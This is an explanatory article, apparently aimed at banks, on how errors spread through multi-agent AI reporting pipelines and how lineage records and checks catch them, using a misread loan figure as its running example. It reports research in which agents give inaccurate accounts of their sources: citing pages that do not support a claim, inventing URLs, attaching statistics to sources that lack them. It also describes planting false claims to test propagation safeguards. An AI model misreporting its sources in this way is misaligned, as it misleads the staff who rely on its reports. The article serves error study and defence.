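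The table shows what could happen in five common arrangements if one agent misreads the second subsidiary's €296 million loan as €269 million.

| Arrangement | How it works | Where the 269 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent passes its output to the next | To every later agent, unless one of them looks at the source |
| Parallel agents with a vote | Several agents do the same job separately, and the majority answer wins | No further, if the others read 296 |
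| Coordinator with subordinates | One agent hands out tasks and combines the results | To the coordinator, which may query it or pass it on to everyone |
| Debate | Agents read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds | To every other agent, alongside any correct answers |
| Feedback loop | A later agent can send work back to an earlier one | Back to the extracting agent, if a later agent suspects a mistake |

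Voting corrects errors well when agents make mistakes independently. If three independent agents each misread a figure 2% of the time, at least two of them misread the same figure only 0.12% of the time, and the vote goes wrong only if two of them also report the same wrong number. In a debate, the agents are independent only in the first round. After that, an agent that read the figure correctly may adopt the wrong number because another agent argues well for it.

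A feedback loop helps only if the earlier agent goes back to the source. If the reviewing agent asks for a second look and the extracting agent only rereads its own table, it will return the same 269, which now appears confirmed. A loop can also pass errors back to earlier agents that had been right.

### Where the 17-fold figure comes from

The most widely repeated numbers on this subject come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). According to its abstract, independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold, while a coordinator limits this to 4.4-fold. The study did not find that a report by independent agents contains 17 times as many mistakes as a report by one agent.

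The researchers, from Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one, three agents worked separately and a final step merged their results. The others used a coordinator, a debate, or a hybrid in which the agents under a coordinator could also message each other. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the same tools and instructions in every setup. They answered questions for junior financial analysts, searched the web, did office tasks and planned how to make objects in the game Minecraft. A revised version of the paper added software engineering and computer terminal tasks.

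The first version defines error amplification as the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The table applies that definition to the paper's average success rates.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failures relative to one agent | Published amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
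| Coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks. A team that failed on every task would have only 1.9 times as many failures, so the 17.2 figure cannot be a ratio of failure rates. The revised version labels the published figures "trace-level" and says they come from an analysis of the tokens in the agents' logs. It defines a separate measure for failed tasks. The 17.2 figure therefore describes text the agents produced along the way, not wrong answers.

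Other results in the same paper show much smaller differences. The rate of factual errors was 4.6% higher for independent agents than for a single agent, and on average 22.7% lower for teams whose agents could check one another. Kim and colleagues also used a single amplification figure per arrangement for every kind of task. In the first version, their statistical analysis linked higher amplification to worse results on tasks with many tools. After they added the two new sets of tasks, that link was no longer statistically significant, but there was still a link with tasks that one agent already did well.

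On the financial questions, which are the closest to reporting, every kind of team did better than a single agent. A single agent answered 34.9% correctly, while a team with a coordinator answered 63.1% correctly and so had 43% fewer failures. Independent agents had about 31% fewer failures than a single agent. Kim and colleagues attribute these gains to the way such questions divide into parts, since one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs. In Minecraft, by contrast, each action changes the conditions for the next, and success fell from 56.8% with one agent to 17.0% with independent agents.

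The effect also depended on the type of error. With a coordinator, agents lost track of earlier information in 8.3% of cases, compared with up to 25.2% for a single agent. Numerical errors fell less, from up to 24.1% to 18.3%, and the hybrid had more of them than a single agent did. The study counted a numerical error only if the result was more than 5% off, so the total in the loan example, which is 3.4% off, would have counted as correct.

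A bank should be as cautious about the gains as about the 17.2 figure. The study's best-supported finding is that teams help less once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks, and any agent that a bank trusted with its numbers would have to do much better than that. With newer models, the results of working independently were mixed. On the web searches, independent agents did 22% worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2 but 11% better with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Most importantly, none of the five arrangements was a chain of specialists like the one in the loan example, where each agent depends on the previous agent's work.

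### When every agent reads the same faulty input

Yu and colleagues did include a chain. They planted factual errors in the five arrangements from the first table and in a mesh, where agents exchange messages freely. Accuracy fell by two to four points on average when one agent received the error, and by 16 to 27 points when the error was in the input that all agents shared. Accuracy was lower with the shared error in every combination of model and arrangement.

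The arrangement still affected how much damage a shared error did. With a model of 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in the feedback loop. Even the largest model, with 122 billion parameters, lost 21 to 33 percentage points, although it had been the most accurate in every arrangement before the errors were added.

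All three models belong to the openly available Qwen family, and the task was to answer questions by combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, so the losses may not be the same size for a stronger model that reads financial returns. The difference between one faulty input and a shared one is more likely to carry over, because it follows from how the agents get their information. Agents can outvote or correct an error that only one of them has, but when they all have it, their agreement is no evidence that they are right. Engineers call a fault that reaches several parts of a system at once a *common-cause* fault.

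Reporting pipelines are prone to common-cause errors because many agents tend to read the same document or table. The misread 269 began with one agent, but after the first handoff all four shared it. If two more reviewing agents read the same table, the report would have three approvals instead of one and still be wrong.

Voting can also make the remaining errors harder to spot. Suppose an agent misreads 2% of figures. A quarter of these errors (0.5% of figures) come from blurred scans that would mislead any agent in the same way, and the rest are random slips. If three agents read every figure and vote, the slips fall from 1.5% to less than 0.1%, but the blurred scans still cause errors in 0.5% of figures. The total error rate drops to about 0.6%, but all three agents agree on nearly nine in ten of the remaining errors. Using a different model for each agent may not solve this, since models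 from different developers can make the same errors.

What the extra agents read matters more. If a second agent extracts the figure from the subsidiary's return without seeing the first agent's table, a misreading becomes an isolated error again, and comparing the two figures will reveal it. But if the return itself is wrong, every agent that reads it correctly will report the wrong figure, and the bank needs a figure from another source, such as the subsidiary's accounts.

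### Predicting where an error will lead

Yu and colleagues also tried to predict how far an error would spread by measuring how each agent responds to one. They ran each question twice, once normally and once with a planted error. A language model compared the two runs and scored, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output had changed. It did this for four kinds of error, including factual errors and unsupported claims.

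Their method, called REPA, assumes that an agent's output changes in proportion to its input. A table of numbers, or matrix, describes each agent's response. An invented example with two kinds of error might look like this:

| | Per unit of factual error received | Per unit of unsupported claims received |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error passed on | 0.8 | 0 |
| Unsupported claims passed on | 0.3 | 0.9 |

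Suppose the agent receives a factual error of 0.5 and no unsupported claims. It passes on a factual error of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and unsupported claims of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the next agent responds in the same way, the factual error shrinks to 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32. The unsupported claims grow to 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.26, because the agent adds new ones to those it received. After a third agent, the factual error is 0.26, about half its original value, and the unsupported claims are 0.33. Unsupported claims have become the larger problem, much as Boeing's wrong cost turned into "significant cost headwinds" in Singh and Pawar's experiment.

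When several agents feed into one, the method adds their contributions. If a writing agent gives equal weight to two analysts and one of them passes on a factual error of 0.40, the writer receives 0.20. If both pass it on, the writer receives 0.40. A second matrix for each agent describes how it combines what it receives. In a feedback loop, the method treats each repeated use of an agent as a separate step. It predicts the change in the final answer by multiplying the matrices along every path and adding the results.

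To test the method, Yu and colleagues estimated the matrices from one set of questions and made predictions for another. They ranked the test conditions by how strongly the error affected the final output. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured orders averaged 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. A simpler method that ignored the agents between the original error and the final output reached 0.47.

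The sizes of the predicted changes were much less accurate. They were off by an average of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler method. A bank could therefore use REPA to help decide which of two designs is more sensitive to errors, but not to forecast how many figures would be wrong.

The measurements behind the 0.84 are also open to some doubt. The language model that scored the changes was told about the planted error and instructed not to treat it as evidence. Yu and colleagues later checked a different scoring procedure against two stronger models and found good agreement on factual errors, but they acknowledge that this does not validate the earlier scores.

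The same idea can be used in reverse to find a faulty agent. For each agent, the method takes the decline in its work and subtracts the amount expected from declines in earlier agents' work. The agent with the largest unexplained decline is the main suspect. This method identified the faulty agent in 77% of tests, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose work had changed most. False alarms fell from 23% to 5%.

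In these tests, however, the faulty agent returned a placeholder instead of an answer. Only missing work counted as a failure, so an incorrect answer would pass. The agent that misread 296 as 269 would have passed because it delivered a complete table. The 77% applies to agents that return no real answer, a fault that is much easier to find than a wrong figure.

Locating a broken agent was still useful for repairs. In a separate test, disabling some agents reduced accuracy to about 17%. Restoring the instructions of the one agent that REPA selected raised accuracy to about 31%, close to the intact system's 32%.

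### How a false statement takes hold

In a debate or a feedback loop, agents can encounter the same error repeatedly. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the spread of an error much as epidemiologists describe the spread of an infection. They draw a dependency graph in which each agent is a point, and an arrow runs from one agent to another if the second reads the first's output.

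In each round, an agent that reads the false statement in one other agent's output adopts it with probability β. An agent that has already adopted it gives it up with probability δ, which plays the same part as the repair rate c in the earlier formula for chains. If k of the agents it reads have adopted the statement, the probability that it does so too is

1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

With β = 0.37, the value Xie and colleagues estimated for a mesh, the probability is 37% with one such agent and 84% with four. The formula treats each exposure as a separate chance to be persuaded, even if all four agents repeat the same source.

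An error that starts small will grow at first if β × ρ is greater than δ. Here ρ (the spectral radius of the graph) measures how densely the agents are connected, taking loops into account. If five agents all read one another, ρ is 4 and β × ρ is about 1.5. The estimates of δ were between 0 and 0.025 in every arrangement, so agents hardly ever gave up the false statement once they had adopted it.

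This condition is of little use for a reporting chain. If information flows only one way, ρ is zero and the condition is never met, but an error can still reach every later agent. Xie and colleagues describe their risk measure as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated forecast.

The researchers tested six popular software frameworks for building agent teams. They put a false statement, an outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the first agent's standing instructions. They identified three weaknesses from the results.

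The first, *cascade amplification*, is the growth of a small error into a failure of the whole system. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even though some teams included a reviewer. The notice spread one agent at a time in chains, to all the subordinates at once in teams with a coordinator, and to nearly every agent within three steps in meshes. These rates are probably higher than they would be for a wrong figure in a table, because developers train models to follow standing instructions.

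*Topological fragility* means that the damage depends on where the error enters. When the coordinator received the false statement, it spread to all the agents in both frameworks tested. When a subordinate received it, the average spread was 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. A coordinator can therefore contain a subordinate's mistake. In the loan example, the extracting agent is the first in a line, and its influence is similar to a coordinator's because all the other agents depend on its table.

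The evidence for *consensus inertia*, the idea that errors become harder to reverse over time, is weaker. Xie and colleagues intervened at the second, fourth or sixth step and counted the rounds that the error had already affected, which came to 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9. An error will almost always have affected more rounds by the time of a later intervention. The higher counts mean there is more to clean up, but they do not show that agents resist a late correction.

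### Stopping errors between agents

Xie and colleagues also built a safeguard that sits between the agents and leaves their connections unchanged. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a graph of claims it has already confirmed. The graph records where each claim came from and which other claims support or contradict it.

The safeguard passes claims that follow from confirmed ones. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the safeguard holds back the whole message and returns it to its author with the evidence. It treats new claims that fit neither case as uncertain. The strict mode checks all uncertain claims against outside evidence. The balanced mode checks only those from influential agents, such as a coordinator, and the fast mode passes uncertain claims on with a warning label.

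For the test, the researchers planted false claims in three of the frameworks to mislead the agents. The table compares the safeguard with asking each agent to review its own work.

| Protection | Final result free of the error | Usable result free of the error | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
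| Safeguard, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Safeguard, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Safeguard, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The strict mode used almost three times as many tokens as the fast one for a gain of five points. Some results were weaker than these averages, and in one framework the fast mode kept out only 58% of one type of error. The difference between the first two columns matters more for a rival method that judged whole messages instead of single claims. It kept the error out of 79% of final results, but only 11% of runs produced a usable result free of the error.

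Blocking was essential. When Xie and colleagues kept the detection but removed the step that holds back false claims, only 3.1% of final results were free of the error, compared with 2.2% with no protection. The system also used nearly five times as many tokens as the unprotected one. The "non-blocking" checks that supervisors found at some banks have the same weakness.

The safeguard depends on what it has already confirmed. It drew its outside evidence from a language model and a knowledge base the researchers had built. Such a knowledge base would not contain a subsidiary's loan to a private borrower unless the bank added it. If the bank loaded the extracting agent's table, the safeguard would confirm 269. If a later agent then went back to the return and reported the correct figure, 296, the safeguard would send that figure back for rewriting because it contradicted a confirmed claim.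 To prevent this, the bank would have to confirm each figure against the return before any other agent could use it.

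## How is data lineage recorded when agents do the work?

Ordinary database software can trace a figure exactly from the query that produced it. A query is a written instruction that specifies which rows to select and what to do with them. Database researchers have developed a theory of where query results come from, which helps show what a pipeline loses when a language model replaces the query.

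### Tracing a figure in a database

Suppose a database holds the three correct loan amounts in rows tagged a (412), b (296) and c (95).

The *where-provenance* of a value is the cell that a query copied it from. The idea comes from Buneman and colleagues' *Why and Where* (2001). Under the definition in Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan's *Provenance in Databases* (2009), the copy must equal the original. The where-provenance of the 296 in row b is therefore a cell in the second subsidiary's return. The misread 269 would have none, because that cell contains a different number, and a program could detect this by comparing the two. The total of 803 has none either, because the query calculated it.

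*Why-provenance* lists the sets of rows that are each enough to produce a result. Suppose loans a, b and c all carry the code of one borrower group, and row g of the customer register gives the group's name. A query for the names of all borrowers returns this name if it finds g and at least one of the loans. The why-provenance is therefore the three sets {g, a}, {g, b} and {g, c}. A plain list of the contributing rows, {g, a, b, c}, would not show that the name would still appear if one loan turned out not to exist.

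*How-provenance* also shows how the query combined the rows. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, wrote it as a polynomial, with multiplication for rows that the query needs together and addition for alternatives. For the group's name, it is

g × a + g × b + g × c

Setting a tag to 0 removes its row. If b is 0, two terms remain and the name stays in the result, but if g is 0, the whole expression is 0 and the name disappears. In an example from Green and colleagues, two results have the same list of contributing rows, r and s, but different polynomials, 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. If row s proves unreliable, the first result can still be derived from r alone, while the second can no longer be derived.

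ProvSQL, an extension for the PostgreSQL database, calculates why- and how-provenance, according to its documentation on the extension library PGXN.

Totals need a further step. In *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011) showed that tags on whole rows are not enough for sums. A total depends on which rows are present, so the database would have to store a separate total for every combination of rows. Three loans have seven combinations, and 20 loans have more than a million. Their solution is to attach the tags to the amounts inside the total:

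a ⊗ 412 + b ⊗ 296 + c ⊗ 95

The symbol ⊗ ties a tag to an amount. With every tag set to 1, the expression gives 803. Setting c to 0 gives 708, the total without the third subsidiary's loan. Setting c to 2 gives 898, the total if someone counts that loan twice. The expression has only one term per loan, so it stays manageable.

The breach of the limit also has provenance. Any two of the loans total at most €708 million, so the bank exceeds the €800 million limit only if all three are present, and losing any one would hide the breach. Queries that select groups by their total, such as "all borrower groups above €800 million", are harder to trace because whether a group belongs in the result depends on the tags. Amsterdamer and colleagues kept the comparison as a symbol until the tags had values. Researchers were still working on such queries in September 2026, when *Provenance of HAVING Queries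 in Semirings with Monus* proposed a way to define their provenance.

Two queries that always give the same answer can still have different provenance. If the group's name appears in both the register and a subsidiary's return, its where-provenance depends on which one the query copied it from. Lineage therefore describes one calculation, and a bank that rewrites a query may change a figure's lineage even though the figure stays the same.

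### From whole systems to single values

Lineage can link whole systems, tables, columns or single values. Suppose each subsidiary's return has five tables, each with 1,000 rows and 20 columns, and the bank copies everything into a central database.

| Level | Links for three returns | What a reader learns about the total |
|---|---|---|
| System | 3 | Which subsidiaries supplied data |
| Table | 15 | Which tables list the loans |
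| Column | 300 | That the amounts come from the column "amount outstanding" |
| Single value | 300,000 | Which cell contains the 296 |

Links between systems, tables and columns change only when someone changes the design. Their main cost is labour, because staff or specialised software have to keep the record of them up to date, which banks have found hard. Links between individual values change with every report and cannot be recorded by hand, so software has to record them as it copies the data. Their main costs are programming and storage.

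Only links between individual values would reveal a misread digit. But a column-level map is better for spotting a wrong definition, because a reader can see at once that one subsidiary's amounts come from "amount outstanding" and another's from "amount agreed". A bank could keep column-level maps for everything and record links between individual values only for figures that could change a decision.

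### A common vocabulary for origins

The systems in a pipeline may each keep records in their own format. *PROV-DM* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, offers a shared vocabulary with three basic types. An *entity* is a thing, such as a document or a number. An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. By this definition, the bank, its employees and the AI are all agents.

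The table applies the main relations to the faulty loan report.

| Relation | Meaning | In the loan report |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | An activity uses an entity | The extraction uses the second subsidiary's return |
| Generation | An activity produces an entity | The extraction produces the table |
| Communication | One activity uses something that another produced | The calculation uses the table from the extraction |
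| Derivation | One entity comes from another | The 269 comes from the cell containing 296 |
| Association | An agent has a role in an activity | The extracting agent carries out the extraction |
| Attribution | An agent is responsible for an entity | The table is the extracting agent's work |
| Delegation | One agent acts for another | The extracting agent acts for the risk department |

In a diagram of the example, each arrow would point from a result to its origin, tracing the words "within the limit" back to the three returns. An agent's instructions can appear in the diagram as a *plan*, an entity with its own history. If an employee rewrites the instructions in May, the record can show which version the April report used.

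PROV does not require a derived value to equal its source, so a record that links 269 to a cell containing 296 is valid. PROV also lets the people or software writing the record decide when one thing derives from another. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas. The painter used the paint and produced a picture, but the picture does not derive from that paint.

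### What changes when a language model does the work

It is very hard to tell which parts of its input a language model used to write a given sentence. The model works from a *prompt*, the text that contains its instructions and source material, and any part of the prompt can influence any word of the answer. If the prompt includes three 40-page returns, all 120 pages are formally inputs to every sentence. A lineage record that listed them all would be complete but almost useless to someone checking a phrase such as "rose modestly".

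Staff also cannot trace a model's total back through a formula. A database can derive the formula for the 803 total from the query, which specifies the amounts to add. A model that reads the three returns and writes "803" produces the number through billions of small calculations that staff cannot read as a formula.

Rerunning the model once without a passage can't show whether that passage affected the answer, because the answer may change from one run to the next anyway. Staff would have to run the model many times both with and without the passage, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model.

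Asking the model for its sources is easier, but its reply is itself generated text. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, points out that a model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on stored information it never mentions.

A bank can avoid some of these problems by giving the model less to do. If the calculating agent writes a query and a database runs it, the total has exact provenance again. The agent may still write the wrong query, but staff can read it. Extracting figures from scanned pages and writing the text need a model, so those steps need the most detailed records.

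### What PROV-AGENT records

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extended the PROV vocabulary to cover AI agents. Some agent-building software already logs prompts and responses, but usually keeps them apart from the records of other programs, so someone who finds a bad response cannot easily see what happened to it afterwards. The team wanted both kinds of record in one connected graph.

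PROV-AGENT treats an AI agent as one kind of PROV agent. It adds two activities, running a tool and calling a model. Each model call links to the prompt, the response and a description of the model, including its name, provider and settings. The provenance graph also includes the ordinary programs in the workflow, the data they use and produce, the machine each step ran on and the load the step put on it.

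An open-source system called Flowcept collects this information while the workflow runs. A programmer adds a one-line marker above the code for each tool. Whenever an agent runs the tool, Flowcept saves the inputs and outputs and links them to that agent. The programmer also wraps the language model in code that saves every prompt and response. If a tool relied on a model's response, Flowcept links the two. The record therefore does not depend on the agents' own accounts of what they did.

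Souza and colleagues based their demonstration on a metal 3D printer that builds a part layer by layer. Sensors measure each layer, a physics model predicts how different settings would affect the next one, and another program scores the options. An agent running on GPT-4o then chooses a setting, taking its earlier decisions into account. One bad choice can therefore affect all later layers, much as a wrong total in one quarter distorts the change reported in the next.

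The evaluation consisted of five questions that staff could answer from the graph. Each has a counterpart in the loan example.

| Question about the printer | Counterpart in the loan report |
|---|---|
| What is the full lineage of a decision, back to the first input? | Which returns are behind "within the limit"? |
| What did the agent decide for layer 2, from which options and for what reasons? | What did the writing agent conclude, from which figures and for what stated reasons? |
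| What were the prompt and response behind a surprising decision? | What did the extracting agent receive and return when it produced the 269? |
| How did a decision influence later steps? | Which totals and sentences relied on the 269? |
| Where did faulty data originate, and how did it spread? | Which step first produced the 269, and which reports are affected? |

The demonstration shows that the graph can contain the links needed for these answers. It used a workflow that imitated the printing process, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was not finished. Souza and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary and published no figures on how much the recording slowed the system or how often it missed something. The software stored only each agent's identifier and name, although the design allows for more details, such as the versions of its tools, which a bank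 that often changes its agents would need.

The links connect whole prompts with whole responses. In the loan example, a reader could follow them to the prompt containing the second subsidiary's return but would still have to search the return for the 296. The questions about errors also apply only once someone has noticed a faulty decision.

### What ran and what supports a claim

Wang and colleagues' survey calls the record of a run *execution provenance* and the record of what supports or contradicts a claim *evidence tracing*. A log of everything that ran does not show whether the sources support the report's claims, because something can influence a conclusion without justifying it. Suppose an agent leaves out the third subsidiary's loan because of an outdated note in its memory that the subsidiary has closed. The note explains why the total is 708 but is not evidence that 708 is correct.

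The survey defines nine relations in four groups, each of which needs a different kind of test.

| Group | Relations | How to establish them | In the faulty loan report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Use, generate, update | Software can usually log them directly | The calculating agent read the table and produced 776 |
| Content | Derive | Check whether one item is a transformed version of another | The 776 comes from 412, 269 and 95 |
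| Cause | Trigger, depend on | Usually, change or remove something and run the step again | With 296 in the table, the verdict would have been different |
| Support | Support, contradict, invalidate | Compare what the items say | The return's 296 contradicts the table's 269 |

Even a complete log of procedures would not contain the contradiction unless someone had compared the two numbers.

The survey also distinguishes between links that software records during the run, links that a person or a model infers afterwards, and links that an agent declares itself, such as the citations in its text. Declared links are the weakest. A single accuracy figure for all three kinds would be misleading, because the many reliable log entries would mask bad citations.

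*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) similarly argues that existing records for agents that write scientific reports often don't show which sources support each claim and how. There is little evidence yet on how well any system records these links from beginning to end. None of the 26 benchmarks and datasets in Wang and colleagues' survey tests the complete chain.

### How often citations support their claims

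However, there are many measurements of citations in web research. *Deep research* systems use agents to search the web and write long reports with citations. They resemble reporting pipelines, except that they choose their own sources.

The most basic question is whether a cited page exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that 5% to 18% of the web addresses cited by ten models and agents did not open. For 3% to 13%, the Internet Archive had no copy, which suggests that most of these addresses never existed. This problem is fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool, the share that did not open fell below 1%. However, a smaller model given the same tool kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

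A working link is poor evidence that the page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models and used a language model to compare each claim with the cited page. The table shows some of the commercial models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on the right topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
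| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so a reader who only glanced at the sources would not have noticed the drop.

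However, the scoring was strict. Uncertain cases counted as failures, and a citation at the end of a passage was applied to all the uncited sentences before it, though it may have been intended for only some of them.

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and found that 30.6% of 761,495 citations misrepresented their source. The rate ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% across ten models. Most citations were either fully supported by the source or had no basis in it. Answers with more citations had a lower failure rate, 28% compared with 35%. This is consistent with the result on tool calls, because a model can search many times and cite few pages, but it means the number of citations is a poor guide to their quality.

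These percentages cover only the citations in a report. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also looked for unsupported claims. In August 2025, 58% of the citations in Perplexity's deep research reports were accurate, but 97.5% of the relevant statements had no support in any source the report listed. The figures for GPT-5's deep research were much better, at 79.1% and 12.5%.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined the agents inside three openly available systems. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation had one that supported them, compared with 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model.

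A true sentence can fail this test. For example, a sentence in the loan report would fail if it gave the €803 million total but cited only the first subsidiary's return. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were statements that the agent's own input did not support. In the rest, the agent had relied on input without a citation or left out needed citations. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were unsupported statements. The main agent often attached a precise statistic to a source that did not contain it.

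In AI-Q, the web search agent made mistakes in 3.8% of the extracts it copied from single pages, but in 62% of the sentences that summarised several pages together. Some citations in MS-Agent's final reports pointed to another agent's notes instead of a source document, so readers could not follow them back to the source.

Hirsch and colleagues then gave AI-Q's main agent the original extracts instead of another agent's notes. In a larger set of tests, the share of supported sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so the true gain could be smaller or larger. A language model judged whether sentences were supported, and its verdicts matched human verdicts on 76% of 50 sentences.

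Citations can also disappear during editing. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that when one system, Sonar, was told to reflect on its drafts and revise them, 68% of the resulting reports contained no citations.

A bank's pipeline has some advantages over these systems. Staff can choose the sources in advance, and software can attach a cell's identifier to each number it copies, so no model has to write the citation. The measurements also provide little evidence about tables, because Hirsch and colleagues excluded them and Seo and colleagues dropped citations whose text was only a table or code. We therefore still don't know how often an agent would link a loan to the wrong cell.

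### A minimum record for the 803 total

A reviewer should be able to rebuild the correct total without rerunning a model. No standard prescribes exactly what to record for this, but the errors in the loan example suggest a minimum.

| What to keep | In the loan report | What it lets a reviewer do |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The subsidiaries that must report and the companies in the borrower group | Notice a missing loan |
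| Sources | An unaltered copy of each return, with its date and version | Notice an outdated return |
| Locations | The page and cell for each loan | Find the 296 without searching |
| Values | Each amount as extracted, with its unit, currency and definition | Notice a misread digit or an amount in dollars |
| Calculation | The formula or query and any exchange rates | Repeat the addition |
| Manual changes | The old and new values, who made the change and why | Understand why a figure differs from its source |
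| Limit | The document that sets it at €800 million | Check that the bank has exceeded it |
| Text | Links from each claim to the figures behind it | See which numbers a phrase depends on |
| Model calls | The prompt, response, model version, settings and time | Find out how a wrong value arose |

To rebuild the total, the reviewer checks that all three subsidiaries are included, opens their cells to confirm the values 412, 296 and 95, and adds them up. The reviewer doesn't need the record of model calls for this, but it is useful if a value is wrong and staff want to know whether the agent misread the page or received a bad copy.

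PROV-AGENT could supply the model calls and the inputs and outputs of each tool. The bank itself would have to add the scope, because a log of what the agents read cannot show what they should have read. It would also need the extraction software to save the location of each value.

The record needs protection against later changes, especially if people outside the bank will read it. A common method is to calculate a short code, or *hash*, from each file and store it. If anyone alters the file, its hash no longer matches the stored one. This works only if the bank keeps the stored hashes where neither the pipeline nor its operators can change them. Wang and colleagues' survey found that the published descriptions of the monitoring and provenance systems it reviewed, including PROV-AGENT, mentioned no such protection. Saved prompts contain the same confidential customer data as the returns,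 so they need the same access restrictions.

### When the record is complete and the report is wrong

Even a complete record can describe a wrong calculation. Suppose the third subsidiary's €95 million includes a €10 million loan that the first subsidiary also reported. The expression a ⊗ 412 + b ⊗ 296 + c ⊗ 95 would still describe the addition accurately, and a reviewer who repeated it would get 803 again. But the bank's true lending would be €793 million, which is within the limit. To find the mistake, the reviewer would need to compare the two subsidiaries' individual loans, which the returns may not list.

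A report can also misrepresent a correct source. Suppose that, according to a footnote in the second subsidiary's return, the €296 million excludes money the bank has promised the borrower but not yet paid. If the writing agent describes the amount as everything the bank could lose, the citation still leads to the right document and cell, and the numbers match, so a program that compares them would find no error. Only someone who reads the footnote and knows whether the bank's limit covers promised loans would notice the mistake.

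## How can errors be caught, traced and corrected?

A pipeline needs several checks, because a record of origins does not detect errors by itself and no single check finds every kind of error in the loan example. When an error gets past every check, staff have to trace it to its cause and repair everything that depended on it.

### Arithmetic in ordinary code

The calculating agent can pass the three loan amounts to a short program, which adds them the same way every time, instead of adding them itself. In Sinha and colleagues' test, GPT-5's results corresponded to about one mistake in 10,000 additions. At that rate, a bank that used a model to add a million figures per quarter would make about 100 mistakes.

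A program can also compare the total with the limit and give the writing agent the words "exceeds the limit by €3 million" instead of two numbers to interpret. A second program can then reject any draft that lacks those words.

Most of the effort goes into writing the code and testing it on cases with known answers. JPMorgan's faulty formula would have failed such a test. Without a test, a mistake in the code goes into every report. Code also cannot detect a wrong input, so a program that receives 269 will still produce 776.

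### Handoffs with fixed fields

When agents pass free text to each other, a missing detail leaves no visible gap. A *typed handoff* is more like a form, with one row for each subsidiary and separate fields for the amount, currency, date, definition and source cell. Each field accepts only certain values, and software rejects the form if a row is missing, the currency is blank or the date is from last quarter.

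In the loan example, this would catch the missing third subsidiary and the outdated return. It would also catch the dollar amount if the agent recorded the currency correctly. The 269 would pass because it is a valid amount. If the return is a spreadsheet, a program can use the source field to open the cell and compare the two numbers, but it cannot do this with a scanned page.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined the messages between agents in 824 logs and sorted the errors into four types.

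| Type of error | Share | Possible case in the loan report |
|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption: a wrong value or a malformed structure | 36.8% | The table contains 269 |
| Data gap: a missing detail | 29.1% | The table gives no currency |
| Referential drift: agents use a name for different things | 27.3% | "The group" includes a company in one table but not in another |
| Capability gap: the task does not suit the agent | 6.8% | The writing agent has to convert currencies |

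Fixed fields are best suited to preventing data gaps and referential drift, which together made up 56% of the errors. Lin and colleagues did not test forms, so nobody knows how many of these errors a form would have prevented.

A required field can also create errors. If a return does not state its currency, an agent that has to enter one may guess euros, so the form should accept "not stated". Repairing badly formatted output is also risky, because bad formatting can be a sign of other mistakes. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, compared software that repaired such answers with software that discarded them. With repair, the first two accepted answers were both wrong on more steps. Running the agent again is therefore safer than repairing a malformed table.

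### Reconciliation and control totals

Reconciliation compares a figure with an independently obtained figure that should equal it. A *control total* is a sum calculated at the source, which the receiver recalculates to check that nothing changed on the way. Suppose the bank's finance department's own ledger shows €803 million of lending to the group. The pipeline's total is €776 million, which is €27 million less.

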